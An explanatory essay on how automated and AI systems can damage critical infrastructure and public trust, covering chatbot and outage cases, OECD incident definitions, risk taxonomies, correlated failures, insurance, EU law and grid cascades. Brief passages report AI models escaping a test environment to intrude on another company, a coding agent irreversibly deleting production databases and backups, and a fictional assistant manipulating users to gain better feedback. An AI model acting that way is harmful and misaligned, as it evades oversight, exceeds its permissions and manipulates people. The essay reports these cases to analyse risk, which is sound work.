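# How automated systems can damage critical infrastructure and erode trust in institutions

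## What critical infrastructure, institutions and trust are

A societal-scale hazard is something that could harm services or institutions that a whole population shares. These services include electricity, water, hospitals and payments, and the institutions include courts, elections and science. Software now helps run nearly all of them, and AI systems do a growing part of that work, so a fault can affect people who have never used the software.

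In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

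On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled Windows computers around the world. Mass General Brigham, one of the largest health care systems in the Boston area, cancelled all non-urgent operations, procedures and visits that day (CBS News, *Microsoft outage forces Mass General Brigham to cancel non-urgent surgeries, hospital visits*). Cooley Dickinson (2024), a hospital in the group, told patients that the group's staff could not open patient records or schedules. GBH's *Microsoft outage disrupts care at Mass General Brigham hospitals* (2024) reported that emergency rooms stayed open and that other hospitals nearby had not cancelled procedures. The outage also reached a clinic in Ithaca, New York, where a patient, Sahana Singh, arrived for a heart test and learned that she would have to wait two weeks (ABC News, *Tech outage halts surgeries, medical treatments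 across the US*).

Moffatt chose to ask the chatbot, could have opened the page it linked to, and knew whom to sue. Singh had made no choice about anyone's security software and had nothing she could have checked. The security software did more damage because so many other people's services depended on it, not because it was more sophisticated. No decision by an AI system caused the hospital outage, and Air Canada never told the tribunal what sort of program its chatbot was.

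### Critical infrastructure: a town's water supply

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, communications, hospitals and payments, whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy. A town's water supply is a convenient example because it has few parts and they are easy to picture.

Pumps lift water from a treatment works into a raised tank, and gravity carries it from the tank to the taps. Sensors measure the level in the tank, the pressure in the mains and the amount of chlorine. Their readings go to a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer. Many times a second, it reads the sensors, applies stored rules and switches equipment on or off. One rule might start a pump when the tank level drops below three metres and stop it at five. In a control room, an operator watches the same readings on a screen, gets an alarm when one leaves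 its normal range, and can change a threshold or start a pump by hand.

Suppose the level sensor sticks at four metres while the pump is off. The controller has no other information about the tank, so the pump stays off while the town drains it. The operator's screen also shows four metres. Unless someone compares that figure with the pressure readings, the fault may go unnoticed until taps run dry.

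The sensors, the controller and the screen are operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, as distinct from office computing. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives much the same definition and adds that every critical infrastructure contains some. A fault in the water company's billing software sends out wrong bills, while a fault in the controller can empty a tank or flood a street. Much of this technology grew out of older physical systems to which engineers added computers, often in place of a physical control, according to a passage of the guide quoted in Industrial Cyber's *New NIST SP 800-82r3 document published focusing on expansion in scope*. For example, a float valve shuts when rising water lifts it, and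 replacing it with a program introduces passwords that can be stolen and updates that can go wrong.

The supply also depends on things the water company does not own. Pumps need electricity. If the power fails and the works has no generator, the town has only the water left in the tank, which may last some hours. Outlying sites send their readings over radio or a telephone network. If that link fails, a controller beside the pump can keep applying its rules, but the operator sees old readings or none. A controller that takes its level reading from a tank across town must fall back on a default.

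A programmable controller always responds the same way to the same readings, and an engineer can print out its rules. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with limited human approval of each step. If a manager asked an agent to cut the cost of pumping, it might look up electricity prices, read the maintenance log, rewrite the pump schedule and send the new one to the controller, without anyone approving each step. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, gave Moffatt bad advice but left Moffatt to buy the tickets.

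### Institutions and trust

Countries disagree about which systems count as critical infrastructure. Some include the financial and electoral systems, according to *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. People rely on elections in a similar way to physical infrastructure, and few could check an election for themselves.

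An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that people rely on for a public purpose, such as the courts, the press, elections, science or a tax authority. An organisation is a particular body of people with premises and a budget. The press can carry on after a newspaper closes. A court can remain intact as an organisation, with its building, judges and funding, but weaken as an institution if people stop bringing disputes to it or the losing side stops obeying its rulings. Some bodies are both organisations and institutions. A tax authority employs staff in offices, and it is also an arrangement under which people declare their income and expect their neighbours to do the same. Damage to that arrangement appears in what taxpayers do, usually later than damage to the offices appears in the accounts.

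Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution without checking its work, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that reliance. Moffatt's case illustrates both, though an airline is hardly an institution. The chatbot did not deserve Moffatt's trust, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot and saw no explanation of why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

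People's trust in an institution can rise or fall independently of its trustworthiness. A laboratory that has invented its water test results for years keeps the town's trust until people fall ill, so residents go on drinking water they ought to boil. An electoral office may count every ballot correctly, yet voters reject the result because a forged recording has convinced many of them that it cheated. A fall in trust is therefore not a harm in itself, since it can be a correct response to an institution making worse decisions. Surveys can measure trust, but finding out whether an institution deserves it requires auditing its work.

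The forged recording would probably be synthetic media, which means images, audio, video or text that someone has made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Much synthetic media deceives nobody, such as a film with an openly artificial narrator.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and harm

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Exposure is who and what the hazard could reach, vulnerability is how badly it would affect them, and harm is the damage that results. In the town, the level sensor is a hazard because it can stick, and every household on that tank is exposed to it. A dialysis clinic with no water storage of its own is more vulnerable than a family with bottled water. Harm begins when the clinic has to send patients away. A water company can reduce the hazard with a second sensor, the exposure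 with a smaller supply zone, and the vulnerability with a reserve tank at the clinic.

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Their example is really about exposure, since a possible explosion at a chemical plant poses a greater risk in a densely populated area than elsewhere.

For AI, the OECD's terms turn on whether harm has happened yet. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

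- (a) injury or damage to people's health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) breaches of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental rights, labour rights and intellectual property;
- (d) harm to property, to communities or to the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance, or a series of either, that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the definitions of incident and hazard in its common form for reporting such events.

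Near misses count as hazards. If an AI system ran the town's pumps and let the tank fall to its last half metre before an operator stepped in, that would be an AI hazard. If the taps ran dry, it would be an AI incident under (b). Moffatt's loss would be an AI incident under (d), where Perset and Aranda place financial harm, but only if the chatbot was an AI system. The outage at Mass General Brigham was neither an AI hazard nor an AI incident, because a conventional software fault caused it.

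Two categories are more severe than an ordinary AI incident. A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm of one of the other kinds, and disruption to infrastructure must be "serious and irreversible" to qualify. A blackout that engineers ended after two days might not qualify unless someone died or it caused some other serious harm. A serious AI incident counts as an AI disaster if it stops a community or society from working normally and could strain or overwhelm its ability to cope.

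The list has no separate category for damage to trust. Perset and Aranda put disinformation under (c), and harm to democratic processes under (b) or (d), depending on whether a country treats elections as critical infrastructure. A slow loss of confidence in the courts could perhaps count as harm to communities, though the incident would be hard to date. The OECD's explainer *Name it to tame it* lists financial loss and the number of people affected among the measurable aspects of harm, and adds that others, such as reputational harm, are harder to quantify.

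### Three ways in which harm begins

Harm to shared services and institutions can come from accidents, deliberate attacks, or the accumulation of lawful, ordinary uses. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. A sensor might stick, or a benefits program might keep applying a rule that parliament has repealed. In an attack, someone wants the harm or accepts it to get something else, usually money. An intruder might change a pump's thresholds, or a forger might release a fake recording of an election official.

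Accumulation is a less familiar source of harm. Each user does something legal and sensible, but together they demand more than the service can handle. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, which is harmless until a million copies persuade a million people to go at once. Ten thousand garden sprinklers whose software picks the same cheap hour could drain a town's water tank in the same way. An appeals office can be overwhelmed when every claimant can produce a ten-page appeal in a minute.

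The origin of the damage matters mainly because it affects what can be done afterwards. After an accident there is a faulty part or rule to find and fix, and after an attack there is a culprit. After an accumulation investigators may find neither, and no single user has much reason to stop, so the remaining options are to limit use, charge for it or build more capacity. Some events fit more than one category. For example, an attacker may exploit a sensor that would eventually have failed on its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar distinction between accidents, misuse and structure in a 2019 essay, which Critch and Russell cite.

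### How two taxonomies divide the ground

Critch and Russell classify harms to society from AI, "or algorithms more broadly", by accountability. They ask whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. The method comes from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and work down through branching conditions until they have covered every possibility. Critch and Russell's tree yields six types of harm, which match the three origins only roughly.

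| Type in *TASRA* | What it covers | Nearest origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Automated processes do harm for which no one in particular is primarily responsible | Accumulation |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A technology has far more impact than its makers foresaw | Accident or accumulation |
| 3. Worse than expected | A well-meant technology with a large intended effect turns out harmful | Accident |
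| 4. Wilful indifference | Makers do not care enough about the side effects to change course | None fits well |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals turn the technology to harmful ends | Attack |
| 6. State weaponisation | States use it as a weapon | Attack |

Critch and Russell admit that a scheme can cover every risk and still be useless, such as one that sorts risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their own scheme is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but less useful for working out what might break. Infrastructure is not one of its six types, and a dry water main could belong under any of them, depending on who did what.

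Two invented stories under Type 3 do describe distrust and damage to institutions. In one, an email assistant gets better feedback when it makes its users nervous about the people they write to, and over some years much of the population grows distrustful. In the other, governments negotiate through a mediation program that soothes officials while the treaties grow more complex. Eventually the governments depend on the program to handle foreign affairs, and trade declines. Both stories make a mechanism easy to follow, but because they are fiction, they don't show how likely it is.

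In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) sort risks by the kind of harm instead. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, so the taxonomy doesn't cover a controller that only runs pumps. They selected 86 academic documents from 1,781 search results and used them to identify 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to it. They take the term "systemic risk" from the European Union's AI Act, where it means a large-scale risk to society. In finance, the term usually means the risk that linked failures will bring down a whole financial system.

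Uuk and colleagues place public trust in social and political institutions under the category "Democracy". A neighbouring category, "Information", covers large-scale influence on how people communicate and come to know things. Infrastructure has no category of its own, but they quote a recital of the AI Act that mentions interference with critical infrastructure and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Their list of sources of risk also includes heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors, common platforms that become central points of failure, and network links along which a fault can cascade.

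The lack of an infrastructure category in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy is not evidence that infrastructure is safe. They describe the taxonomy as a first version, based on a rapid review of studies, many of which were not peer reviewed, and they take no position on how plausible any of the risks is. They also conclude that systemic risks from AI usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden event. That description fits a slow loss of trust much better than a power cut, and it may partly reflect which subjects academics have chosen to write about.

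## How harm to a society differs from harm to a user

Moffatt could go to a tribunal as a single customer who had lost a known sum to one company. Smuha (2021), a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues in *Beyond the individual* that some harm from AI never produces a claimant like that. She distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, and defines each as a wrongful setback to someone's interests.

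Her main example is a police facial recognition system that misidentifies people of colour more often than others. A man whom officers wrongly stop suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to the people of colour whom the system scans. Societal harm is damage to everyone's interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. White people who never pass the camera share that interest.

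Smuha's other examples are about institutions too. In one, a campaign uses personal data to manipulate voters. In another, officials approve an AI system's recommendations without the knowledge to assess them, so nobody is really answerable for whether the decisions are lawful. Infrastructure fits her scheme less neatly. When a town loses its water supply, most of the harm is collective in her sense, because it falls on many individual households. Her definition of harm also requires wrongdoing, so the loss wouldn't count as harm if nobody did anything wrong.

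### People who never used the system

Like Sahana Singh, most people whom a failure of shared services harms never chose the software that failed.

Consent doesn't solve this, because people can only consent for themselves. A user who accepts a privacy notice lets a company analyse her data, and the company can use what it learns to target somebody else. If the targeting sways an election, it affects people who have never heard of the service. Smuha calls this the egocentrism problem. People give up a protection in return for something they want, which also weakens any case others might bring on their behalf.

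A harmed third party can still be a single, identifiable victim. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own models, which had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and therefore little leverage, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. But the company knew what had happened and whom to blame.

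### Harm that jumps at a threshold

If a billing program overcharges ten people by the same amount, the total harm is roughly ten times the harm to one person. Harm from failures in shared services often doesn't scale this way. If one clinic closes for a day, neighbouring clinics can see its patients, but not if every clinic in the region closes.

Suppose 1,000 clinics run the same scheduling program. On any given day, it has a 1% chance of failing at each clinic, which then has to close. An average of 10 clinics close each day, whether they fail independently or all 1,000 fail together.

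The spread around the mean does change, and it depends on r, the correlation between failures at any two clinics. If r is 0, knowing that one clinic is down gives no information about the others. If r is 1, either all of them fail or none does. Even at r = 0.1, knowing that one clinic is down raises the chance that any given other clinic is down from 1% to about 11%.

To get the spread, score each clinic 1 if its program fails that day and 0 if it works. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and any two scores have covariance rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

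variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

With r = 0, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so on most days between 4 and 16 clinics close. With r = 0.1, the variance is about 999 and the standard deviation is about 32. Because the mean is only 10 and the number of closures can't fall below zero, this implies many days with few closures and a few days with very many. How many clinics close on the worst days depends on the pattern of failures, which r alone doesn't determine. The last two patterns in this table, for example, have the same mean and correlation.

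| Pattern | r | Ordinary days | Bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated failures | 0 | About 10 clinics close | Practically none |
| Rare total failure | 0.1 | About 10 close on nine days in ten; on nearly all the others, none | All 1,000 close, one day in 1,000 |
| Frequent partial failure | 0.1 | None close | About 109 close, one day in 11 |

Suppose the region's hospitals can take in the patients of up to 50 closed clinics. With unrelated failures, closures practically never exceed that number. In the second pattern they far exceed it about once in three years, and in the third they exceed it almost every fortnight.

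The correlation matters because each closure does more damage once patients have nowhere else to go. If every closure did the same damage, the long-run total would be the same in all three patterns, which each average 10 closures a day. The program's failure rate is 1% in every row of the table, so a health ministry can't judge the risk to society from the per-user error rate alone. It would also need to know how failures cluster, which depends largely on what the clinics have in common, and how many closures the region can absorb.

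### Whether societal harm is only a sum

Smuha describes societal harm as going "over and above the sum of individual interests". An obvious objection is that a society has no feelings or money of its own, so any damage to it has to fall on somebody. If people stop trusting the courts, for example, the harm falls on creditors who go unpaid and tenants who don't bother to contest an eviction. If we add up everyone's losses, including those of people not yet born, no further harm seems to remain, since even the interest in living in an equal society belongs to individual people.

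The objection seems right that the total harm to a society is the sum of the harms to individuals. Smuha's examples don't refute it, because in each of them the people who share the interest are also the people who lose. Even so, researchers can't measure that total by studying one user at a time. What a patient loses when a clinic closes depends on how many other clinics have closed, so they can't calculate each person's harm separately and then add up the results. The total also includes harm to people who never used the system, whom a study of its users would miss. Smuha could argue for different legal remedies on these grounds alone, without claiming that harm to a society exceeds the sum of individual harms.

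### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

Insurers are a good test of that reply because their business is adding up individual losses, and they have no stake in anything beyond the total. They still treat simultaneous losses differently, because pooling clients does not make such losses predictable. If failures are unrelated, the standard deviation is about 31% of the mean for 1,000 clinics and about 3% for 100,000, so an insurer with enough clients can predict its payouts and keep a modest reserve. If failures are correlated at r = 0.1, the standard deviation stays above three times the mean, however many clients the insurer adds.

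According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that caused a thousand losses at once.

Some insurance policies treat widespread harm differently from harm to a single customer. Chubb (2021), a large insurer, offered an endorsement (an amendment to a standard policy) that set separate limits for "Widespread Events" in its cyber insurance, so concern about shared software predates the current generation of AI. Tom's Hardware, again citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread ones. In its risk management guidance, Chubb says that AI is making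 insured losses more correlated, among other changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, also says that some insurers exclude a single AI failure that affects many customers at once.

Most of the exclusions in the news are much broader. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest stops a general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Terms like these would bar both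 a single claim over a defamatory chatbot answer and ten thousand claims over one faulty model. They are evidence that insurers are uneasy about AI in general, but only weak evidence about correlated losses.

It is also unclear how widely insurers will use the exclusions. CSIS cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damages, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. But approval only gives an insurer the option, and AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its own. In July 2026 a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead.

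Cyber insurers have partly taken the opposite approach and now explicitly cover AI, often with a lower cap. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a client with $5 million of cover might collect only $500,000 on an AI claim. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, says AI extensions typically come with such caps or other conditions.

Many older policies cover AI losses because nobody thought to exclude them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure falls under this "silent" cover, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The company also estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. But it sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry told the *Financial Times* that such warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to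 push new products.

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers would not cover correlated losses. The United States created a backstop for nuclear accidents in 1957 and one for terrorism in 2002, and Britain set up a terrorism pool in 1993 after bombings in London. CSIS wants Congress to prepare something similar for AI, though it acknowledges that the nuclear model would need major changes. The nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known sites, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes.

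CSIS also argues that AI is harder to insure than ordinary cyber risk, because an ordinary breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that run the same software. This overstates the difference, since CSIS's own precedent for correlated AI losses is the CrowdStrike outage, in which conventional software failed at many companies on the same morning. Insurers still assess AI risk mostly by judgement. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in 2025, it found that most answers were based on opinion rather than data.

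### Undoing the harm and noticing it

Money can undo most of the harm in a case like Moffatt's. Harm to infrastructure is often temporary too, because pumps restart and clinics reopen, but a patient who died in the meantime is a permanent loss. Damage to an institution may last longer, since people who heard about a wrong decision may still distrust the institution after it corrects the mistake. This is plausible but hasn't been measured here. Irreversible harm isn't limited to societies. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted one company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The company was PocketOS.

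The societal harms Smuha describes are much harder to see than a blackout or an oil spill, partly because they appear late and partly because they build through repetition. An official who approves one automated recommendation without checking it does little damage to the rule of law. If thousands of officials do this for years, courts and citizens may find that nobody can explain the decisions any more, and by then it is hard to tell which system or habit caused the problem.

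The person affected is badly placed to spot any of this. A man whose benefit claim fails sees one refusal, and often doesn't know that software was involved. Only someone with records of many decisions can see a pattern, and usually only the organisation running the system has them. Even good records can mislead, because in the clinics' pattern of rare total failure, about seven years in ten pass without a day on which everything fails.

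Smuha therefore wants a public body to track the effects of AI on interests such as equality and the rule of law, much as the European Environment Agency reports on the environment. She concedes that the rule of law is harder to measure than air pollution and suggests breaking it into parts, as existing indices do.

### Who can sue

A claimant normally has to show that a defendant infringed her own rights or harmed her own interests. Smuha describes several ways a claim can fail when the harm is societal. Victims may not know about the harm or may be unable to prove what caused it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. They may also know about the harm but find it too small to justify the cost of a case, which she calls the threshold problem. For example, if a million people lose ten euros each, the total loss is ten million euros, but few of them would hire a lawyer to recover their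 ten euros.

Finding a defendant can be just as difficult. Components from different suppliers may interact inside one system, several people in an organisation may shape how it is used, and many organisations may run similar systems. If only the combined effect does harm, each party can fairly say its own part was minor.

Group actions help with collective harm. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, a proposed class of job applicants is suing a maker of hiring software for discrimination. But a class action still needs members who can point to an injury, which would be hard for people who have only lost some of the protection of a sound legal system. There are exceptions, such as the Dutch *Urgenda* case of 2019, in which claimants successfully used individual human rights to challenge their government's climate policy. Smuha notes, however, that courts in such cases typically still ask for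 evidence of individual harm.

She draws on environmental law to get around this problem. Under the Aarhus Convention, members of the public can obtain environmental information from public authorities, comment on proposed projects, and challenge decisions that break the rules, without showing that they have suffered personally. European law also requires an environmental impact assessment before work starts on projects likely to have significant effects. She proposes similar rights and assessments for AI that public authorities use. These would let people object before a system goes into service, though they wouldn't compensate anyone for harm already done.

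### Lawful systems and the gap in EU law

Five years later, *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), took up Smuha's argument. It argues that EU law largely fails to cover cumulative harm from lawful AI systems. It focuses mainly on systems that influence what people see and do, such as social media video recommenders. A user who lingers on a weight-loss video gets more of them, and then more extreme ones. Each video may be legal and each recommendation harmless, yet millions of recommendations that push in the same direction could change what a population believes or how it behaves.

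Kommerskollegium finds a different gap in each of the main laws:

- The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, makes the largest ones assess systemic risks. It sets no enforceable threshold at which the slow effects of lawful content trigger action.
- The AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that cause harm and regulates listed high-risk uses, which leaves out most gradual influence. Its labelling rules tell people that content is artificial but don't limit how far it spreads.
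- Product safety law can cover harm to mental health, but in practice only when the harm is concrete, immediate and traceable to a product.

No single authority is responsible for the gaps between them. Kommerskollegium compares this with the early regulation of chemicals, when laws dealt with one substance at a time and missed the effect of repeated exposure to many. It wants regulators to treat recommender systems and addictive design as central risks under the Digital Services Act and to get better access to platforms' data, but it doesn't ask for new legislation.

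The phrase "blind spot" in its subtitle is probably too strong. The Digital Services Act already names risks to civic discourse and elections. Kommerskollegium acknowledges this in a footnote, where it attributes the weakness to enforcement. The European Commission has also used the Act against a design feature rather than illegal content. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, which rewarded users for engaging with the app, because the rewards might be addictive.

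There is too little evidence of harm to support the argument. Kommerskollegium says that large experiments have shown algorithms changing people's emotions and political participation, but the two experiments it relies on most are from 2012 and 2014, well before today's generative AI. It acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how large filter bubbles are and how they affect society, and that hardly anyone has measured the effects on trade. A small effect on each person could still matter across a population, but regulators would need to estimate its size before they could set a threshold.

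It is also unclear who would decide that lawful content had distorted the public's view. One of Kommerskollegium's examples is a feed that favours claims that EU digital regulation suppresses innovation. Many people sincerely hold that opinion, and a regulator that acted against its spread would be shielding itself from criticism. Rules on how recommender systems work, or on researchers' access to platform data, avoid most of this difficulty because they don't require anyone to decide which opinions have spread too far.

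## How one failure spreads through connected infrastructure

The 1,000 clinics that ran the same scheduling program closed at the same time because they shared a fault. Services can also fail in a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. A cascade can reach companies whose own equipment was working properly.

### Four kinds of dependence

In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sorted the links between infrastructures into four kinds. Electricity, telecoms and the town's water supply illustrate all of them:

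- Physical: one service needs what another produces. The town's pumps need electricity, and many power stations need cooling water.
- Digital (the original term is "cyber"): one service needs information that another carries. The water company reads its distant tanks over a telephone network, and the power company switches substations over one.
- Geographic: the services are in the same place. If a power cable, a phone line and a water main all cross one bridge, a flood can take out all three.
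- Logical: the link runs through prices, rules or people's decisions. In a blackout everyone phones home at once, and the network jams even though its equipment is sound.

Geographic dependence makes systems fail at the same time, which isn't really a cascade. Physical, digital and logical dependence can pass a failure from one system to another. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, noted that most analyses focus on the physical and digital links and neglect the logical ones, which are harder to draw on a map.

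Some infrastructure systems depend on each other. If a town loses power, its phone masts run on batteries for a few hours and then stop. The water company can then no longer monitor its tanks remotely. The power company can no longer reach its repair crews, so the blackout lasts longer than the original fault alone would have caused.

When two systems depend on each other, backups make the loop hard to notice, because the second failure may come hours after the first. A service may also depend on something its customers have never heard of. Rinaldi and colleagues cite the 1998 failure of a single telecommunications satellite, Galaxy 4, which cut off service to most pagers in the United States, including doctors' pagers.

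### The simplest model of a cascade

A branching process is the simplest mathematical model of a cascade. Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. The first failure causes m others, those cause m² between them, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If each failure causes an average of m further failures, and m is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − m) failures, including the first. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 increases this total only from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it from 10 to 100. If m is above 1, the total has no limit in this formula's underlying sum, and a cascade may continue until every connected component has failed.

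The total number of failures varies widely around its average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the usual assumption when many components each have a small chance of failing, the variance of the total is m/(1 − m)³.

| m | Expected total failures | Standard deviation | First failures that cause nothing further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
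| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | About 1,000 | 37% |

When each failure causes an average of 0.9 further failures (m = 0.9), four in ten faults cause no further failures, while about one in 60 grows past 100 failures. An operator could therefore watch a grid for years, see almost only small faults, and not know how close m was to 1.

Heavy loading raises m because when a line disconnects, the power it carried moves to the remaining lines almost instantly. If ten identical parallel lines each carry 80% of their capacity and one fails, the other nine carry about 89% each, and nothing else happens. If each line was carrying 95%, the other nine have to carry about 106%. Once one of those disconnects, the remaining eight have to carry 119%. Real lines have different amounts of spare capacity, so m rises gradually with load instead of jumping. Grid operators normally plan for the loss of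 any single component, but a second failure can happen before they have rearranged the flows.

The model holds m constant, although each failure in a real grid changes the odds of the next one. It doesn't account for location, so a failure in one city is as likely to spread to the far end of the country as next door. It also doesn't account for speed, although operators can do far more about a cascade that takes an hour than one that takes a minute. The arithmetic is the same whether the first failure comes from a tree, from many data centres disconnecting at once or from a deliberate attack.

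### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani, Paul and colleagues (2009) modeled two networks that depend on each other. A 2010 follow-up with the same title uses the example of power stations and the servers that control them. In the basic model, each station is paired with one server, and neither works without the other. Each must also stay connected to the main body of its own network. When a station fails, its server fails too, which may cut other servers off from the main body of their network. Those servers and their stations then fail, and failures keep spreading between the two networks until no more occur or both networks have failed completely.

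The outcome depends on k, the average number of links per node (a node is a station or a server). Let P be the fraction of nodes that still work. In a single random network, a node has no link to the working part with probability e^(−kP), so

P = 1 − e^(−kP)

With two networks, the node and its partner both need such a link, which squares the right-hand side:

P = (1 − e^(−kP))²

The first equation has a nonzero solution whenever k is above 1. The second has one only when k is above about 2.45, so a pair of interdependent networks needs more than twice as many links to stay connected. As links become scarcer, the working part of a single network shrinks smoothly to zero, but in the pair it drops abruptly from about half of the nodes to zero.

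Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, meaning nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failures but make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. The pair is more fragile because a hub fails when its partner in the other network fails, and that partner may have very few links.

The model connects nodes at random, but engineers don't connect substations that way. In the model, a power station stops as soon as its control link fails. In practice, local controllers and staff can keep it running, and phone exchanges have batteries. The model also treats connected nodes as working nodes, but a connected substation can be overloaded, and one that is cut off can keep running on a local generator. The 2010 follow-up relaxes one assumption by letting some nodes work without a partner. Because of these differences, the figure of 2.45 isn't useful as a design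 rule for a grid. The more general result, that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one, is more believable, but how strongly it applies to a given country depends on that country's backups.

### North America, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand. The task force published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* in 2004.

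The trouble began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. At 13:31 a generating unit near Cleveland shut down, which left the area short of voltage support. At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed without warning, so the operators heard no alarms and assumed nothing was wrong.

At 15:05 a major transmission line sagged into a tree and disconnected. It was carrying only 44% of its rated load, so overloading was not the cause. Its power moved to other lines, which heated up and sagged further as they carried more current. A second line, at 88% of its rating, touched a tree at 15:32, and a third, at 93%, did so at 15:41. Neighbouring utilities phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no sign of it on their screens. Smaller lines then began to overload.

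At 16:06 one more major line disconnected, and the cascade spread beyond northern Ohio. By 16:13 it had largely stopped spreading across the north-east. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarised the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which grids need to control voltage. The alarm failure didn't disconnect any lines, but it deprived operators of nearly two hours in which they could have acted. During that time, the remaining lines had less and less spare capacity.

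### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, about 55 million people in Spain, Portugal and a small part of France lost power, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* by Bialek (2026), an engineer at Imperial College London. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of the power it was using and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identifies it as the first blackout in Europe to spread through excessive voltage.

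Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between equipment on a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one can produce it. This is why losing load on the lines was dangerous in Spain, whereas in Ohio the problem was too much load. Reactive power is also hard to send over long distances, so operators have to control voltage locally.

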